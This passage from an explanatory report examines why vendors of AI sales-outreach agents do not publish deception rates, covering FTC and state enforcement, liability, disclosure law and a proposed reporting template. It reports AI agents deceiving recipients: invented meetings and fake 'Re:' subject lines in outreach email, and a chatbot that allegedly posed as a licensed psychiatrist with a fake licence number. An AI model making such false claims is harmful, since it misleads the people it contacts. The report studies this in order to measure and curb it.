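Showing that an error rate is that low requires a lot of evidence. By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to support its figure with 95% confidence, assuming the rate was per summary.

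Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure again, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* describes hiring an independent auditor as an alternative. Neither the settlement nor the order against Workado requires publishing an error rate. The legal risk of publishing a figure is therefore well documented, but it is only an inference that outreach vendors stay silent because of it.

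Neither case involved an accurate but unflattering figure. A vendor might still worry that such a figure would be used against its customers. Under Washington State's amended email law, for example, liability for a misleading subject line depends on what the sender knew. An overall rate of 4% wouldn't show that Rotamere knew about any particular email. But if the vendor's report listed the fake "Re:" as a common problem, a plaintiff could argue that Rotamere should have checked for it.

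Keeping its deception rate private gives a vendor limited protection, because a court can order it to hand over internal test results. A vendor that fears lawsuits therefore has some reason not to measure deception at all.

### Whose statements have regulators challenged?

US regulators have brought many cases over exaggerated claims about AI products, which lawyers call "AI-washing". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses.

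The case closest to outreach is against Air AI, which sold AI agents meant to replace sales and customer-service staff. In August 2025 the FTC sued the company over promises about earnings and refunds, alleging that some buyers lost as much as $250,000 (FTC, 2025). The complaint also alleged that the agent often couldn't perform basic tasks such as placing calls, scheduling appointments or responding accurately, according to DLA Piper (2025). Even that allegation was about whether buyers got what they had paid for, not whether the agent misled the people it called.

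In another case, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms allegedly told small businesses that an AI tool could listen to people's conversations through their phones and televisions and use them to target ads. The FTC alleged that the firms used no such tool and were reselling email lists from data sellers at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalised orders in August requiring the three to pay $930,000 in total.

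Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, by contrast, concerns what a chatbot told someone. NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that the chatbot allegedly told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number. The company declined to comment on the suit, but said its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer.

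| Company | Statement at issue | Who received it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its software is 98% accurate | Potential buyers | Final order |
| Air AI | Buyers will earn large sums or get refunds | Potential buyers | Settled in March 2026 |
| Cox Media Group | An AI tool listens through people's devices | Potential buyers | $930,000, with orders final in August 2026 |
| Character.AI | The chatbot is a licensed psychiatrist | A person using the chatbot | Suit filed in May 2026 |

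The investigator started that conversation, and the state relied on its medical licensing rules rather than a law about sales messages. No US regulator appears to have brought a case over an outreach agent's false statements to recipients, so vendors have little guidance on how a court would treat a published deception rate.

### Who would answer for the talk in Leeds?

If Rotamere's agent invents a meeting with Dana in an email, at least three companies contributed to the false claim. Rotamere wrote the instructions and supplied the customer records. The vendor built the software that selected the records and sent the email. A model developer trained the model that generated the text.

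Staufer and colleagues found the same division in HubSpot's products, which run on OpenAI's models. They describe the agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or can see what the other contributes. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its software, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model's behavior. Any one of the companies could plausibly argue that another should measure deception, but nobody has shown that this division is why vendors don't publish the rates.

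The law on suppliers is also unsettled. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly on the grounds that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Five months later the agency accused the two smaller firms in the Cox case of supplying Cox with false sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. Mondaq's *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* suggests that the cases differ because Rytr sold a tool that someone might misuse, while the two firms supplied the false claims themselves.

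An outreach agent doesn't fit clearly into either category. The vendor didn't write the sentence about Leeds in advance, but Rotamere may not have asked for it either. A published rate might weaken the vendor's defence by showing that the vendor knew how often its product makes things up. This is again an inference, since no court appears to have considered the point.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has rejected the idea that the agent itself is to blame. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson compared agents to tools at an event in September 2026 and criticised companies for describing them as people to avoid liability. Ferguson also stressed audit trails, and Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed logs showing who authorised each task and what limits applied. Such logs would provide some of the records that a deception audit requires.

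### Definitions, data and demand

Vendors might hesitate to publish these rates because they don't share a definition of what to count. Salesforce defines a hallucination as output that is "factually wrong, misleading, or impossible to verify", while Troutman Pepper's account of the Texas case mentions only false or misleading output. Using the same 1,000 claims from Rotamere's earlier sample, a vendor that counted everything unverifiable could report 30% while a less strict competitor reported 4%.

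The lack of a shared definition of deception is a real problem, but it is a weak explanation on its own, because vendors publish reply rates despite the same problem. Instantly calculates its 3.43% reply rate by dividing replies by emails sent. If each person received four emails and nobody replied twice, almost 14% of recipients replied. SmartReach gives a range where its sources disagree, and vendors could do the same for deception.

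Customers' ownership of the messages also only partly prevents vendors from using them. Instantly combines and anonymises data from thousands of customer accounts, and Lavender analyses the content of emails as well as the replies. To check whether an email is true, a vendor would also need the customer's records, which are more sensitive. But HubSpot's prospecting agent works inside HubSpot's own customer database, so the company already stores many of those records. It could ask a few hundred customers for permission to use them in an audit, though those who agreed might be more careful than the rest.

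Demand for accuracy figures is probably low. Vendors publish figures that matter to the sender, such as meetings, undeliverable messages and spam complaints. But if a recipient believes a false sentence and books a call, the sender gains a meeting and only the recipient is harmed. It is well documented that vendors compete on replies and meetings, but the low demand for accuracy figures is inferred from what they advertise.

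Competing on reply rates can also reward misleading emails. Instantly recommends second emails that "feel like replies, not reminders" and says this style does about 30% better than a formal follow-up. Its example is honest if the sender did write before. But a company that tested new wording every week and looked only at the reply rate could move from a casual follow-up to a fake "Re:" in the subject line and notice only the better results.

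Some vendors of software for lawyers do make public claims about how they handle hallucinations. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (Pacifici, 2026) describes a project by Damien Charlotin that follows how those claims change. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a language model invented, so people who buy this software have their own reasons to ask about errors. Buyers of outreach agents rarely face a comparable penalty.

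Many vendors may never have measured deception. Staufer and colleagues can't confirm this, because their index shows the same blank entry for a company that has never run a test and one that keeps its results private. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the index, but only four of the 30 responses they sought included substantive comments.

The Javo study shows that a vendor can measure unsupported claims. Javo did better than the general-purpose model it was compared with, and a vendor whose product had done worse would have had less reason to publish, so the published figures may be unrepresentative. An audit like Rotamere's also takes hundreds of hours, and a vendor gains little by paying for one unless customers ask for the result.

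### Why some platforms publish more

Meta and YouTube regularly estimate how much of what people view breaks their rules. Their task is easier than an outreach vendor's because they write the rules, hold all the content, and can judge many posts by looking at them. Advertisers who don't want to appear beside violent or hateful posts also have a reason to ask for the figures.

No general law requires these estimates. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to report at least once a year on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. Those indicators measure how often a filter makes mistakes, so a platform could comply fully without publishing how much harmful content people see.

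Pinterest measures it every day but keeps the levels confidential. So even if outreach vendors could calculate a deception rate, many would probably not publish it without pressure from customers or regulators.

### What senders must disclose

US federal law doesn't generally require a company to disclose that AI wrote a sales email. CAN-SPAM requires senders to identify commercial email as advertising, give a postal address and offer a way to opt out. California bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, but the law defines "online" as appearing on public websites and apps, so it may not cover email.

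Article 50 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that answers Dana's questions seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a single cold email counts as direct interaction.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents, and note that business platforms generally leave the duty to disclose to the companies using them. Salesforce's default notice on emails from its sales agent is a partial exception.

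None of these rules requires a company to publish how often its messages are false. The closest requirement is in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include some recruiting software. Once those rules apply, the instructions supplied with such a system must state its accuracy. But the instructions go to the company using the system, so job candidates might never see them. Ordinary sales email also isn't on the high-risk list.

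### The minimum a published rate should state

The Texas settlement offers a starting point by requiring both a definition and a method. For a deception rate, readers need six pieces of information. Here is how Rotamere could report the audit of the month after it corrected its template:

| Item | What Rotamere would publish |
|---|---|
| Population | All 2,000,000 emails sent that month, including follow-ups |
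| Unit | One email |
| Definition | Contains at least one false or misleading claim that matters to the recipient's decision; undisclosed AI authorship reported separately |
| Sampling | A judge labelled 20,000 emails drawn at random from the full log, and human reviewers read a random 1,000 of them |
| Judge error | Sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.971, measured against the reviewers' labels |
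| Estimate and margin | 3.9%, give or take 0.9 percentage points; about another 10% of emails contain a claim that nobody could check |

Leaving out any of these can make the result misleading. If each deceptive email contains one false claim out of six, Rotamere could report a rate of about 0.7% for the same campaign without mentioning that it had counted claims instead of emails.

The test population matters just as much. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained the underlying model to work well only on academic writing. An outreach vendor could mislead in the same way by testing its agent on large companies with detailed websites and advertising the result to sellers who write to small clinics.

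A vendor that reports one rate for all its customers should state how many campaigns it sampled, how it chose them, and how many customers refused to take part. It should also give the dates and the model versions.
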